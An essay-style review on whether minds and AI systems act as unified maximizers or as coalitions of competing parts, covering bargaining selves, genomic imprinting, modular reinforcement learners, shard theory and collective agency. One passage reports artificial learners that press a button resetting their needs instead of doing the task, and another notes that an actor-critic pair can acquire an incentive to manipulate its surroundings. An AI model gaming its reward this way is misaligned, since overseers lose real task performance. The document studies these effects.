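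Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide whether each person gives up his veto. They set the probabilities so that the pair gets anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both people like. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. When no such trio of options remains, a utility function can describe the group's choices.

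### Obstacles to a contract

Once the man has moved to the coast, the self that loves the sea has its 10 units and would be better off vetoing the promotion. If his other self expects this, it will veto the move. The two selves can't ask a court to enforce their deal, as two companies could. Personal rules might enforce it if he expects one broken deal to undermine the rest.

The selves also can't foresee every choice. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart observe in *More is Less* that almost all contracts between people are incomplete, because it is impractical to anticipate every contingency and write down a response. Selves could avoid this by agreeing on fixed weights instead of a list of decisions, but that is risky, because ten offers in a row like the move to the coast would leave the career-minded self 10 units worse off. Selves that expect different offers may not find any terms they both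 like, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between them might help.

Some philosophers and economists deny that incomplete preferences are irrational. The economist Robert Aumann questioned in 1962 whether a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. A student who can't rank a career in music against one in law, even when the salary in law is raised slightly, doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

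Such a person can also avoid missing opportunities by planning ahead. Suppose she has a mushroom pizza, prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and can't rank anchovy against either. She knows she can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. She can rule out keeping the mushroom pizza, because she can get a better one, and still have no preference between stopping at anchovy and trading again for pepperoni. She therefore doesn't need a contract that completes her preferences. If she didn't plan ahead, she would miss the pepperoni, but she also wouldn't see a reason to make a contract.

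Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the members of their committee are oddly farsighted when they sign contracts and shortsighted when they trade. They reply that a designer or evolution could set an agent's preferences in advance, so the agent wouldn't need to look ahead. Planning also works better for one undecided person than for rival selves. Once the man has moved, the self that loves the sea has a reason to abandon the plan, whereas the student has no reason to abandon hers halfway through.

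### When a coalition looks like one maximizer

How closely a coalition resembles a maximizer depends largely on how often it bargains. Suppose the fun-loving self and the writing self bargain only once, over complete plans for the future, and can use coin flips to share the gains. The plan with the largest product of gains then also maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. If the woman uses those weights from then on, she is the kind of unified maximizer that Harsanyi's theorem describes.

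In the party example, the weights are equal. The party and the coin flip are each worth 1 in total and R is worth 0.8, so when the coin picks the party, she is content to stay all evening. If her selves bargained again after the coin landed, she would leave early to write.

A single bargain is more likely to last if the same selves are present throughout, agree about what will probably happen, and can hold one another to the terms. They must also keep to the bargain when the disagreement point changes. A new television series would then affect the woman's weekend only if she wanted to watch it.

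*Selection processes for subagents* raises the possibility that parts of a brain or an AI system could unify by making insurance contracts that cover every possible state of the world. Their combined utility function would still depend on each part's bargaining position when they made the contracts. If the sofa had already been worth 3 to the fun-loving self when the woman's selves made their bargain, she might have kept giving more weight to fun even after the series ended.

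## Genes with conflicting interests in one organism

Bargaining models assume that a person's selves have different goals. Some biologists attribute part of this difference to intragenomic conflict, in which the behaviour that best spreads one gene differs from the behaviour that best spreads another in the same body. A gene's "interest" here means whatever would leave more copies of it in later generations.

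### Why most genes share a fate

Genes are usually passed on only through sperm or eggs, and each copy has an even chance of getting into any given sperm or egg. Anything that gives an animal more surviving offspring therefore tends to spread all its genes equally. Haig (2002), in *Genomic Imprinting*, gives the example of the heart, which works well for 60 or 70 years because a worse heart wouldn't help any gene spread.

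Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if this harms the organism (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). Some bias transmission in their own favor. In fruit flies, one disrupts the development of sperm that carry its rival. Others are inherited differently from most genes. A gene on a male fly's X chromosome can spread by killing sperm that carry a Y, which leaves him with mostly daughters, all of whom get his X. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have their own DNA and normally pass only from mothers to children, so their genes gain nothing from sons.

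Imprinting is a third source of conflict. The mother's ovary or the father's testis adds chemical marks to certain genes, and these marks affect how active each copy is in the child. The marks are reset every generation. If a man passes on a gene he got from his mother, it acts as a paternal gene in his daughter, and as a maternal gene again in her children. Researchers have found about 230 imprinted genes in humans (Higgs, Webberley and colleagues, 2023, *The parenting hub of the hypothalamus is a focus of imprinted gene action*). Silencing a working copy leaves the body without a backup if the other copy is faulty, so biologists have looked for an advantage that outweighs this risk.

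### Whether to help a half-sister

The most widely accepted explanation is the kinship theory, which Haig helped to develop. Suppose Bob can help Maddy, who has the same mother but a different father. If he helps, she has B more surviving offspring and he has C fewer. A gene that Bob got from his mother has a one in two chance of also being in Maddy, while a gene from his father has none. An unimprinted gene acts the same way whichever parent it came from, so natural selection works on the average of the two chances, one in four.

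| Gene in Bob | Chance of a copy in Maddy | Helping spreads the gene if | Net gain if B = 3 and C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprinted, from his mother | 1/2 | B > 2C | +0.5 |
| Imprinted, from his father | 0 | never | −1 |
| Unimprinted | 1/4 | B > 4C | −0.25 |

When the benefit is three times the cost, selection on the maternal gene favours helping and selection on the other two opposes it. If the benefit were five times the cost, only selection on the paternal gene would oppose helping. For a half-sister on his father's side, the results for the maternal and paternal genes would be reversed.

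*Parental antagonism, relatedness asymmetries, and genomic imprinting* (Haig, 1997) showed that such differences in relatedness can favour genes that are active only when they come from one parent. The theory predicts no conflict over people equally related to both halves of the genome, such as a person's own children, but strong conflict over a person's mother, who carries all of that person's maternal genes and normally none of the paternal ones. Paternal genes should make a fetus or baby more demanding, because its mother's other children may have different fathers.

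Haig describes a test by Paul Vrana, who crossed a mostly monogamous mouse species with one in which litters often have several fathers. The young were larger than normal when the father came from the second species and smaller when the mother did. Imprinted genes caused most of the difference.

In mice, two imprinted genes have opposite effects on growth. The active copy of *Igf2*, inherited from the father, produces a growth factor, and the active copy of *Igf2r*, inherited from the mother, produces a protein that breaks it down. Their effects largely cancel out, so the fetus grows to about the size it would have reached without either gene.

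Kennedy and Higginson (2025), in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, ask which side should prevail when genes in one organism conflict. They use Schelling's example of two climbers roped together and arguing on a ledge, where the one more willing to step toward the edge gets his way. In their model, maternal and paternal genes pull a fetus's growth in opposite directions, and pulling harder risks harming the fetus. If every sibling has a different father, paternal genes spread best when the fetus takes all of a disputed resource, while maternal genes spread best when it takes two thirds. At equilibrium the fetus takes 80 percent, slightly closer to the maternal optimum. If a sibling can recover everything that a harmed fetus would have used, the fetus's share falls to 75 percent. Maternal genes have the advantage because they can also spread through the sibling, so they have more to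 gain from the contest and less to lose if the fetus is harmed.

### Haig's account of inner conflict

Haig thinks genetic conflict might help explain why people agonise over decisions. A computer that maximised a single measure of fitness would work out the best option and take it, whereas a person may spend a whole day on a choice when either option would have been better than losing the day.

Spurrett's *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* (2016) sets out three explanations of intrapersonal conflict that Haig offered in a 2006 essay. The conflict may be only apparent, it may reflect the limits of what natural selection can perfect, or parts of the mind may really disagree about ultimate ends. Imprinting could produce the third kind of conflict if genes from each parent influenced different parts of the brain. Haig calls this idea very speculative. The biologist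 Robert Trivers went further and wrote that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Okasha's *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* (2020) describes Haig as arguing that genetic conflict is analogous to psychological conflict, a weaker claim than that one causes the other.

In *Genomic Imprinting and the Evolutionary Psychology of Human Kinship* (2011), Haig suggests that conflict within a child's genome should intensify when the parents separate, since the mother's next baby will probably be a half-sibling. He also thinks that adolescents may feel some of this conflict when deciding where to live and whom to marry, because these choices can affect the two sides of the family differently.

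### Imprinted genes in the brain

If imprinting affects motivation, it should affect the brain. *Systematic investigation of imprinted gene expression and enrichment in the mouse brain* (Higgs, Hill and colleagues, 2022) found that imprinted genes are over-represented in the adult mouse brain, particularly in neurons.

In 1996, Barry Keverne and colleagues reported on mouse embryos that combined normal cells with cells whose DNA came only from mothers or only from fathers. Mice with extra maternal cells had smaller bodies but larger brains, and these cells contributed heavily to the cortex, which is important for planning. Paternal cells were more common in the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and other drives. Haig speculated that the old opposition between reason and passion might roughly correspond to this division. But he said he had no good explanation for the pattern, and the pattern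 doesn't show that a larger cortex served the interests of maternal genes.

Higgs, Webberley and colleagues found many imprinted genes active in neurons that control parental care, and tested one, *Magel2*. Normally only the copy inherited from the father works. They gave mothers an hour to collect three scattered pups and rebuild their nest. All the normal mothers succeeded, but only 56 percent of those without a working copy did. The rest retrieved all their pups but did not build an adequate nest. Fathers and virgin females without a working copy also had trouble caring for pups.

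This shows that an imprinted gene can affect social behaviour, but it fits the kinship theory poorly. The genes a mother inherited from each of her parents are equally likely to be in her own pups, so caring for those pups shouldn't by itself put the genes in conflict. *Mother and Offspring in Conflict* (2015) replies that a mother may also help to raise other females' pups, and may be more closely related to them through one of her parents. *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care* (2008) describes a rival theory that doesn't require conflict. Jason Wolf and Reinmar Hager proposed that imprinting evolved because it helps the traits of mothers and offspring fit together.

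Researchers have also studied mostly one side of the supposed conflict. In *Investigating the Contribution of the Imprinted Gene Asb4 to Parental Care*, Jones, Higgs and colleagues (2026) note that most work on imprinting and care concerns genes that are active when inherited from the father. They plan to switch off Asb4, which is active when inherited from the mother.

### Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes

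Some of the best human evidence comes from two rare disorders that involve the same region of chromosome 15. Children with Prader-Willi syndrome lack active paternal genes there, and children with Angelman syndrome lack active maternal ones. If paternal genes make babies more demanding, babies with Prader-Willi syndrome should demand too little, and they do suck poorly, cry weakly and sleep a lot. Children with Angelman syndrome smile, laugh and wake unusually often, which may draw more care from their mothers.

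Other symptoms fit less easily. From about the usual age of weaning, children with Prader-Willi syndrome develop an insatiable appetite. This might once have reduced the demands on their mothers by getting them to eat other foods, but that explanation was proposed after the symptom was known. They are also much better than other people at jigsaw puzzles. Haig uses this in *Kinship Asymmetries and the Divided Self* (2008) to show how hard it is to tell which psychological trait natural selection acted on, since skill at jigsaws can hardly have mattered to our ancestors. Researchers also disagree about which of the two syndromes involves more autistic features.

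The evidence on puberty is mixed. If older daughters mostly help to raise younger siblings, paternal genes have less to gain from this help and should bring puberty forward, especially when the younger children have a different father. Girls whose fathers are absent do tend to reach puberty earlier. But people who get both copies of chromosome 14 from their mother also have early puberty, which suggests that maternal genes bring it forward. That would make sense if older children mostly compete with younger ones for food, but then girls with absent fathers should mature later. Haig accepts that the genetic evidence doesn't easily fit the idea that daughters mostly help.

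Both syndromes cause serious disabilities, so some of these symptoms may reflect general damage rather than one side of a genetic conflict. Even the symptoms that fit show only what happens when one set of genes is missing, not that a child with both sets feels conflicted.

### The parliament of genes

A gene that spreads at the body's expense harms most of the body's other genes. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in 1971 that those genes would therefore suppress it, acting as a "parliament of genes" in which the majority usually wins. He used "cabal" for the few genes that benefit and "commonwealth" for the rest.

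Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled when other genes will suppress a selfish gene that shifts a trait away from what is best for the body. A mutation elsewhere that silences the selfish gene does some harm of its own, and it spreads if that harm is smaller than the harm it prevents. If suppression reduces the body's offspring by 10 percent, for example, a selfish gene that reduces them by 5 percent will escape suppression, but one that reduces them by 30 percent will be suppressed and then disappear because it has lost its advantage. Weak selfish genes tend to evolve into stronger ones, which transmit more copies, until suppression can spread. Real suppression probably reduces offspring by much less than 10 percent, so even fairly small distortions should lead to it. Scott and West found the same pattern when the selfish gene was an imprinted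 gene for helping relatives.

New selfish genes keep arising, and a suppressor may take time to appear. If both arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion of a trait over evolutionary time is roughly

k × θ / (1 − θ)

where k is the distortion that an unsuppressed gene causes and θ is the cabal's share of the genome. Scott and West estimate that in women, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus, which would spread best if women had more daughters, make up about 4 percent of the genome. The average distortion would then be about 4 percent of k. If the cabal were half the genome, it would be the whole of k.

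Only about 1 percent of human genes are imprinted, and selection on the rest favours whatever serves the body's average interest. Kennedy and Higginson instead treat all the maternal genes as one side and all the paternal genes as the other, so no unimprinted majority determines the outcome of the conflict. Their assumption would be more realistic if most genes could easily become imprinted, but imprinting silences a gene's backup copy, which probably prevents this.

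Evidence from fruit flies supports Leigh's idea. In most species with an X-linked gene that kills Y-bearing sperm, researchers have found suppressors on other chromosomes. Crosses between species sometimes produce very uneven numbers of sons and daughters, because they separate a selfish gene from the suppressor that had been blocking its effect. Suppression isn't inevitable, though. *Ancient gene drives* (2019) describes some selfish genes that have neither spread through the whole population nor died out, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

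### How much inner conflict genes could explain

Spurrett's main objection is that a contest between genes can produce a consistent animal. Suppose paternal genes make a baby cry more and maternal genes make it cry less. The baby still has a definite tendency to cry, just as it has a definite size. This tendency may not be the best one for its genes as a whole, but that doesn't make the baby inconsistent. Likewise, if the genetic contest leads Bob to count Maddy's welfare at three tenths of his own, he can apply that weight in every choice and be a unified maximizer.

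Genetic conflict does not readily create separate agents in the mind. An imprinted gene can strengthen or weaken a preference, but changing the activity of some genes is unlikely to build a new motivational system. Opposed mechanisms, such as the body's separate sensors for heat and cold, can also serve the same genes.

Spurrett thinks imprinted genes could act on existing divisions in the brain, changing the balance between systems that genetic conflict did not create. If the hypothalamus tends to promote behaviour that spreads paternal genes, and the cortex behaviour that spreads maternal ones, selection could favour paternal genes that enlarge the hypothalamus and maternal genes that enlarge the cortex. A person might then have stronger urges, or more restraint, than would best serve the genome as a whole.

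The kinship theory also covers too few situations to explain most of the conflicts that people complain about. It predicts no effects of imprinting on dealings with strangers or on choices that affect only the person who makes them. The theory applies to smoking only if smoking, or some broader trait such as impulsiveness, has affected the two sides of the smoker's family differently. Even then, Haig expects imprinted genes to influence general tendencies rather than individual decisions. They might make a smoker more impulsive overall, but they wouldn't explain why he throws his cigarettes away one night and buys more the next morning.

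Mixed feelings about relatives are a more promising case. A boy may both love and resent a new maternal half-sibling, but he could feel the same about a full brother who takes up his mother's time. Haig's theory would gain support if such ambivalence were consistently stronger toward maternal half-siblings than toward full siblings, among children who had lost the same amount of their mother's attention and been through similar upheaval at home.

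## Whether natural selection favours a unified mind

Imprinted genes can account for only a few kinds of inner conflict. Most of an animal's genes gain or lose together, so we might expect natural selection to produce a mind with a single goal. The main argument against this is that brains are limited. An animal can't work out how each choice will affect its number of descendants, and the best decision-making system its brain can support may consist of parts that compete.

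### The case for unity

The genes behind every part of a mind depend on the same body to be passed on. If a wolf eats a deer before the deer breeds, the genes behind the deer's hunger are lost along with the genes behind its fear. Selection therefore shouldn't favour a hunger system that overrides fear more often than is good for the deer.

Conflict also wastes time. Suppose a squirrel can get 10 units of food from an hour in an oak, or 8 from an hour in a beech. If it spends the first quarter of the hour undecided, it gets at most 7.5, less than if it had gone straight to the beech. Haig notes that people who agonise over a decision lose time in the same way. An animal with circular preferences could also lose out to rivals, much as the stamp collector loses money.

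The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that biologists can sensibly treat an organism as an agent only to the extent that its traits share a purpose. A cheetah's long legs, flexible spine and sharp eyes all evolved because they helped cheetahs catch prey and so leave more offspring. If half these traits had evolved to spread one set of genes and half to spread another, no single goal would explain the whole animal. Genetic conflict over how much a baby demands from its mother is a small exception to this unity.

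Okasha's condition is about what traits evolved to do, so a deer torn between hunger and fear can still meet it. To conclude that selection favours a unified maximizer, we must also assume that a single evaluator is the best way to serve a single purpose.

### Goals that stand in for fitness

An animal can't learn from its own reproductive success, because the results come too late, but it can learn from a full stomach within the hour. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, compare natural selection to an employer who can't make each decision for a worker but can influence what the worker cares about. Selection can give organisms only proxy goals, such as satisfying hunger or feeling secure, that led to more descendants in the past.

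Different proxies track different contributions to fitness, so an animal is likely to have several. A brain could combine food, warmth and safety into one score, so the proxies need not compete. But the best weighting of each depends on circumstances, and selection can set it only by what worked for earlier generations.

An organism can also satisfy a proxy without serving its purpose, as when people eat sweets or use contraception. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines a version of this problem in artificial learners, which can press a button that resets their needs instead of doing the task meant to meet them. Having several drives may limit the damage. A rat that presses a lever for a drug might stop when it gets hungry enough, but one that cared only about the drug would have no reason to.

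Price and Jones think selection may also have shaped how people treat probabilities. In northern Kenya, goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, yet herders prefer to keep both animals. Herds grow by multiplication, so one disastrous year can cancel many good ones. A household with a mixed herd of mostly camels has nearly a 70 percent chance of surviving in the long term, compared with 0.4 percent for one that keeps only goats.

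Suppose good and bad years are equally common. One herd triples in a good year and shrinks to a fifth of its size in a bad one, while another grows by 10 percent every year. The risky herd has the higher average growth, but after one good year and one bad year, 100 animals have become 60. The steady herd has grown to 121. A herder who compared average growth would choose the risky herd. He would choose the steady one if he overestimated the chance of a bad year, putting it above 68 percent instead of 50.

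Price and Jones prove that such pessimism can maximize fitness in their model, even though it is incompatible with expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its actual probability. However, a herder who maximized the expected logarithm of his herd's size would also choose the steady herd, and he would be a unified maximizer. Price and Jones need pessimism in the model because they assume that people's scale of value reflects only how a choice affects survival and fertility, and can't also adjust for variation between years. Their result shows how one part of a mind could make up for the limits of another, but it doesn't show that selection rules out unity.

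### Why a limited brain might contain rivals

Livnat and Pippenger (2006) pose a stronger challenge to unity in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*. They analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limitations, an optimal system can include "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even though the whole system has a single purpose. Conflict can therefore arise inside a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective.

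This kind of conflict doesn't require any part to have its own route to reproduction, as a selfish gene does. The result also means that we can't treat internal conflict as a defect just because it looks wasteful. But the result shows only that an optimal system can contain such conflict, not that every good decision-maker must be divided or that any particular human conflict is useful.

Limited storage is one reason natural selection might favour a mind made of separate parts. Suppose an animal has four needs, each of which can be at any of ten levels. A complete list of the best response to every combination would have 10,000 entries. Four mechanisms that each respond to one need would require only 40 entries, plus a rule for combining their outputs. The animal would sometimes choose badly, because how far it should walk for food may depend on how thirsty it is. But if its brain has room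 for only a few hundred entries, separate mechanisms may be the best it can do.

Parts of the brain may also lack information about one another. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a coordinator that divides limited resources among competing brain systems, each with private information about how much it needs. A coordinator that already had this information could simply allocate the resources.

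Conflict can even improve a joint decision. *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* describes a model in which individuals work out who is dominant over whom, and the group combines their judgments. Conflicts of interest could make the resulting hierarchy reflect fighting ability more accurately, which would benefit everyone. The individuals are separate animals, however, so the model supports the idea of useful conflict within one brain only by analogy.

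### One learner for each need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a divided design with a unified one. A simulated animal moved around a grid with four resources in different places. Its internal level of each resource fell slowly unless the animal replenished it. All four levels started at 0.5, and the animal had to bring them to 5 and keep them there. It could see only the squares around it and had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

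The animal learned by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting its estimates of how much reward each would bring. In the unified version, one neural network earned reward by reducing a combined measure of how far all four levels were from their targets. In the divided version, four smaller networks each earned reward for one need. Each network scored the four possible moves, and the animal usually took the move with the highest total score. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable connections. Dulberg and colleagues used the discount factor that worked best for the single network.

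Dulberg and colleagues measured how far the levels were from their targets, on average, during the second half of the animal's life. The single network did better when it began with a long period of mostly random moves, which let it explore. With almost no random moves, the four networks did as well as the best single networks or better. They suggest that the conflict itself made the animal explore. When hunger determined the route, the thirst network learned about places it would never have led the animal to.

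The divided version also handled a sudden change better. Halfway through, the experimenters fixed one of the levels at 20, far above any earlier value. The single network lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the four networks kept them steady.

Some of this advantage probably came from the formula for the combined measure, which was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four deviations. With one level stuck 15 units from its target, bringing another from 2 units away to 1 unit away reduced the combined measure by only about 0.03. The network responsible for that second level received a reward of 3 for the same improvement. A single network rewarded with the sum of the four separate rewards would have kept the stronger signal, so this test doesn't show that robustness requires four separate networks.

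*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the same team's work to a wider variety of environments. The divided animals again explored without outside prompting and adapted better to change. They also continued to meet their needs well as those needs multiplied. The team attributes these benefits to the extra exploration and to the separate networks' ability to represent what they learn more efficiently.

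Later research both supports and limits these findings. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a single learner that regulated two needs, so division isn't necessary when needs are few. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, networks made of specialised modules handled new tasks better than undivided networks, even when the latter had trained for much longer. But those modules divided the work of navigating and had no opposing goals. Some of the four networks' advantage may likewise come from dividing the work rather than from conflict.

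Dividing a network into parts doesn't guarantee that the parts will specialise, either. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that modules generally specialised only when the separation between them was extreme. The four networks in the homeostasis experiments were under more pressure to specialise because each received a different reward.

Adding up separate scores can also fail badly. Suppose a hungry, thirsty animal stands at a fork, with food one step to the left and water one step to the right, and taking either makes the other disappear. One network values reaching the food at 10, another values reaching the water at 10, and a step's delay reduces each value to 9. If each network estimates rewards as though it will choose every later move, both value a pause at 9. The pause therefore scores 18 in total, while each path scores 10, so the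 animal stays where it is and repeats the same calculation at the next step. A single learner would value the pause at only 9, because the animal can have only one of the two rewards, and would start walking.

### Quick grabbers and careful planners

Planning takes time, which can be a disadvantage when others compete for the same food. *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making* (Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues, 2015) models a population with two types of individual. The automatic type grabs food quickly and eats it all at once. The controlled type is slower but spreads each find evenly over the time until it expects another.

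Eating a fraction z of a find in one day adds z / (a + z) to fitness, and large meals are more wasteful when a is smaller. If a is 0.15, eating a whole find at once adds 0.87. If food turns up every five days, eating a fifth of a find each day adds 0.57 a day, or 2.86 in total. If food turns up every day, there is no reason to save any, and both types get 0.87.

The outcome depends on how plentiful food is and how much the automatic type gains from its speed.

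| | Speed gives a small advantage | Speed gives a large advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Food is scarce | Planners take over | Whichever type is already common takes over |
| Food is plentiful | Both types persist | Grabbers take over |

When food is scarce and competition is fierce, a population of grabbers can remain that way even though everyone would be better off as planners. Suppose individuals find food every five days on average when everyone is of the same type. Planners then gain 0.57 a day and grabbers 0.17. If a lone planner among grabbers gets only a tenth as much food as they do, it gains 0.12 a day, less than their 0.17, so planning can't spread. A lone grabber among planners might get nearly twice as much food as they do, but it gains only 0.33 a day, less than their 0.57, so grabbing can't spread there either.

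The numbers of each type can also rise and fall indefinitely. If planners slowly make food more plentiful, perhaps by inventing better tools, grabbers do well. Toupo and colleagues found that these cycles occur only when the environment responds with a long enough delay. They suggest the cycles could help explain the rise and fall of civilisations, but human societies have often collapsed within a few generations, which leaves little time for genetic change.

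Each individual in this model is entirely one type, so when both types persist, the result is a mixed population rather than a divided mind. *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* (Tomlin, Rand and colleagues, 2015) simulated individuals that could both act automatically and plan. Each inherited a fixed probability of overriding its automatic response and planning instead. It could eat stored food only while planning, which protected the store from its own impulses. When an individual acting automatically and one that was planning found the same food, the one acting automatically always got it.

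The simulated populations began with no planning, and small mutations could raise or lower the probability of planning. Planning did not always spread. Even where it was useful at first, its spread could reduce its advantage, so that the level of planning kept oscillating or eventually fell to zero.

These simulations offer a reason why fast routines survive alongside planning, but they explain less about why the two should conflict. Individuals chose at random whether to plan or act automatically. An animal that grabbed food when rivals were near and planned when it was alone could do better than one that switched at random. A unified maximizer that accounted for the time thinking takes would behave the same way.

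### When division pays

Limited computing power favours separate mechanisms mainly when an animal's needs are easy to separate. If the best place to drink hardly depends on how hungry the animal is, separate mechanisms for hunger and thirst work almost as well as a shared one. If all the good grass is near the wolves, almost every decision affects both food and safety, and mechanisms that each track only one of these will often produce the wrong choice. Frequent trade-offs like this make it more valuable to evaluate needs together.

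A changing environment can favour division again. If salt becomes much more important, for example, an animal with a separate estimate of how much salt each place provides can give that estimate more weight and keep what it has learned about food and water. An animal that stored only one total value for each place would have to relearn those totals. This flexibility is worth much less in a stable environment.

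Selection acts on what an animal does and on the energy and tissue its brain requires. If two brains produce the same behaviour with the same energy and tissue, selection won't favour one just because its parts agree. A divided brain can also produce unified behaviour by combining its drives with a fixed formula. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that even drives whose weights change can fit a single scale. If thirst counts for more in summer, for example, we can treat the season as part of the situation the animal is evaluating. But Miura proved in 2022 that several separate rewards can express some goals that no single reward can.

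We should therefore expect the most consistent behaviour in trade-offs that a species has faced often and that mattered a great deal. Deer have long had to weigh food against the risk of predators, and those that did so badly left fewer descendants. People's ancestors never had to weigh nicotine against the risk of lung disease forty years later, so selection could not shape how people make that trade-off. Experimenters could test this by giving animals some trade-offs that their species has often faced and others, of similar difficulty, that it has not. If selection has favoured unity only where inconsistency reduced reproductive success, the animals should be more consistent in the trade-offs their species has often faced, even after equal practice with both kinds.

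## AI systems as composites of competing parts

Engineers sometimes build an AI system from parts with different goals, such as the simulated animals that had one network for each need. A language model, which learns to continue text, is usually a single network, and nobody assigns goals to its parts. Some researchers still expect training to give it several drives that compete or bargain. They take much of their reasoning from human psychology, and parts of that reasoning apply to networks better than others.

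### Shards and coalitions

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre CHAI, gives the example of a person seeing a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such episodes, the person has a friendship "shard", which influences their decisions. Shards resemble Ainslie's interests, because reward creates and maintains both. But an interest becomes dominant when its reward is close, whereas a shard becomes active when the situation resembles those in which reward strengthened it.

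The podcast AXRP (2023) describes shard theory as focusing on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. If the comparison holds, a model that has earned reward for comforting users and for writing working code may have a separate drive, or shard, for each. The Alignment Forum's overview, *Shard Theory*, adds that shards in large networks could be so sophisticated that we could model them as negotiating with one another.

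In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questions the common argument that an AI made of competing parts will, as it gets smarter, keep simplifying its goals until it has a single simple one. He thinks the existing goals may resist. He treats them as subagents that bargain with a further goal of making the whole system more orderly. A crude goal could then keep influence it gained early, much as childhood ambitions still affect adults.

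These accounts rely on four premises that come from thinking about people:

- Reward strengthens whatever led to it, mainly in similar situations, so a learner acquires many local drives.
- Those drives survive as the learner becomes more capable, instead of merging.
- Each drive can keep track of its own prospects and protect them.
- Drives can make agreements that later versions of the system will keep.

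Of shard theory's claims, only its emphasis on context has much support even in people. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, finds that this emphasis matches what psychologists know about conditioning. However, the theory leaves out top-down influences, which can make learning less tied to particular contexts. Someone who decides to become vegetarian, for example, may change how they respond to hundreds of dishes without unlearning their taste for each.

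Ngo admits that the third premise is speculative. He finds it plausible for something as large as a worldview, but less plausible for smaller parts. The interests Ainslie describes don't need this awareness, because reward can select a tactic that works even if no part of the person understands why it works.

To support the fourth premise, Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has to ask what will stop its future self from breaking the ones it makes now. This is close to Ainslie's argument about precedents and has the same gap, because keeping today's promise helps only if it makes later promises more likely to hold.

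### When a group counts as one agent

*Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI researchers lack good mathematics for agents made of agents. A theory in which the parts vote and produce a contract isn't enough, because a contract is a different kind of thing from an agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a test that works at any level. They count a group as one agent if a simpler causal model with a single agent and a single goal correctly predicts what the group will do, including after someone changes its circumstances.

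The first case is a common design for learning systems called actor-critic. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward the action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one, so neither aims for reward itself. Suppose turning left brings a reward of 3 and turning right brings 5. An accurate critic predicts 3 and 5, so the actor turns right. If an engineer cuts the reward on the right to 1, the critic revises its prediction and the actor turns left. Someone who modelled the pair as one agent seeking reward would have predicted both choices.

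Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simpler model is valid for a one-step version of the problem. Their proof also explains how the actor and critic as a pair can have a reason to manipulate their surroundings, even though a standard method for finding incentives implies that neither does individually. But the simpler model leaves out the critic, so it can't be used to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic alone. For example, if the critic wrongly predicted 10 for turning left, the actor would turn left whatever the true rewards were.

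A stone fits the definition of an agent, as one that is indifferent to everything, so Jørgensen and colleagues look for agents whose behaviour changes with circumstances. They also prove that a group can't be an agent of this kind if none of its parts ever adjusts to anything outside itself, as long as the simpler model keeps all the information the group acts on.

Their second case is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen gains from pollution at home and loses from pollution worldwide, and each country votes on how much to emit. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new emissions by treating each country as one agent. The table shows how much this method reduced the prediction error, compared with assuming that nothing would change.

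| Voting rule | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: the largest total benefit wins, and voters pay for the losses they impose on others | 95.0% |
| Median: the middle proposal wins | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: one citizen, picked by chance, decides | −9.3% |

We would expect the first result from Harsanyi's theorem, because a country that maximizes its citizens' total benefit has a single utility function. Median voting did nearly as well without adding up utilities, so a coalition can look much like one agent under other rules too. The last result is harder to interpret because nobody can predict a random draw precisely, so the large error may reflect chance as much as disunity.

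### When every part gains by joining

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent each part of a network as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. A part's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so more probable outcomes have higher utility. They chose this measure because developers train language models to give high log-probability to real text.

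Suppose a model can reply to a question with help, a joke or a lecture, and two equally weighted parts of the model each assign a probability to every reply. To combine the parts, Lee and colleagues multiply the two probabilities for each reply, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to one. This is called logarithmic pooling. The obvious alternative is a simple average of the two probabilities.

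| | Help | Joke | Lecture | Expected utility for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joking part alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 (its own) |
| Lecturing part alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.375 (its own) |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |
| Simple average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |

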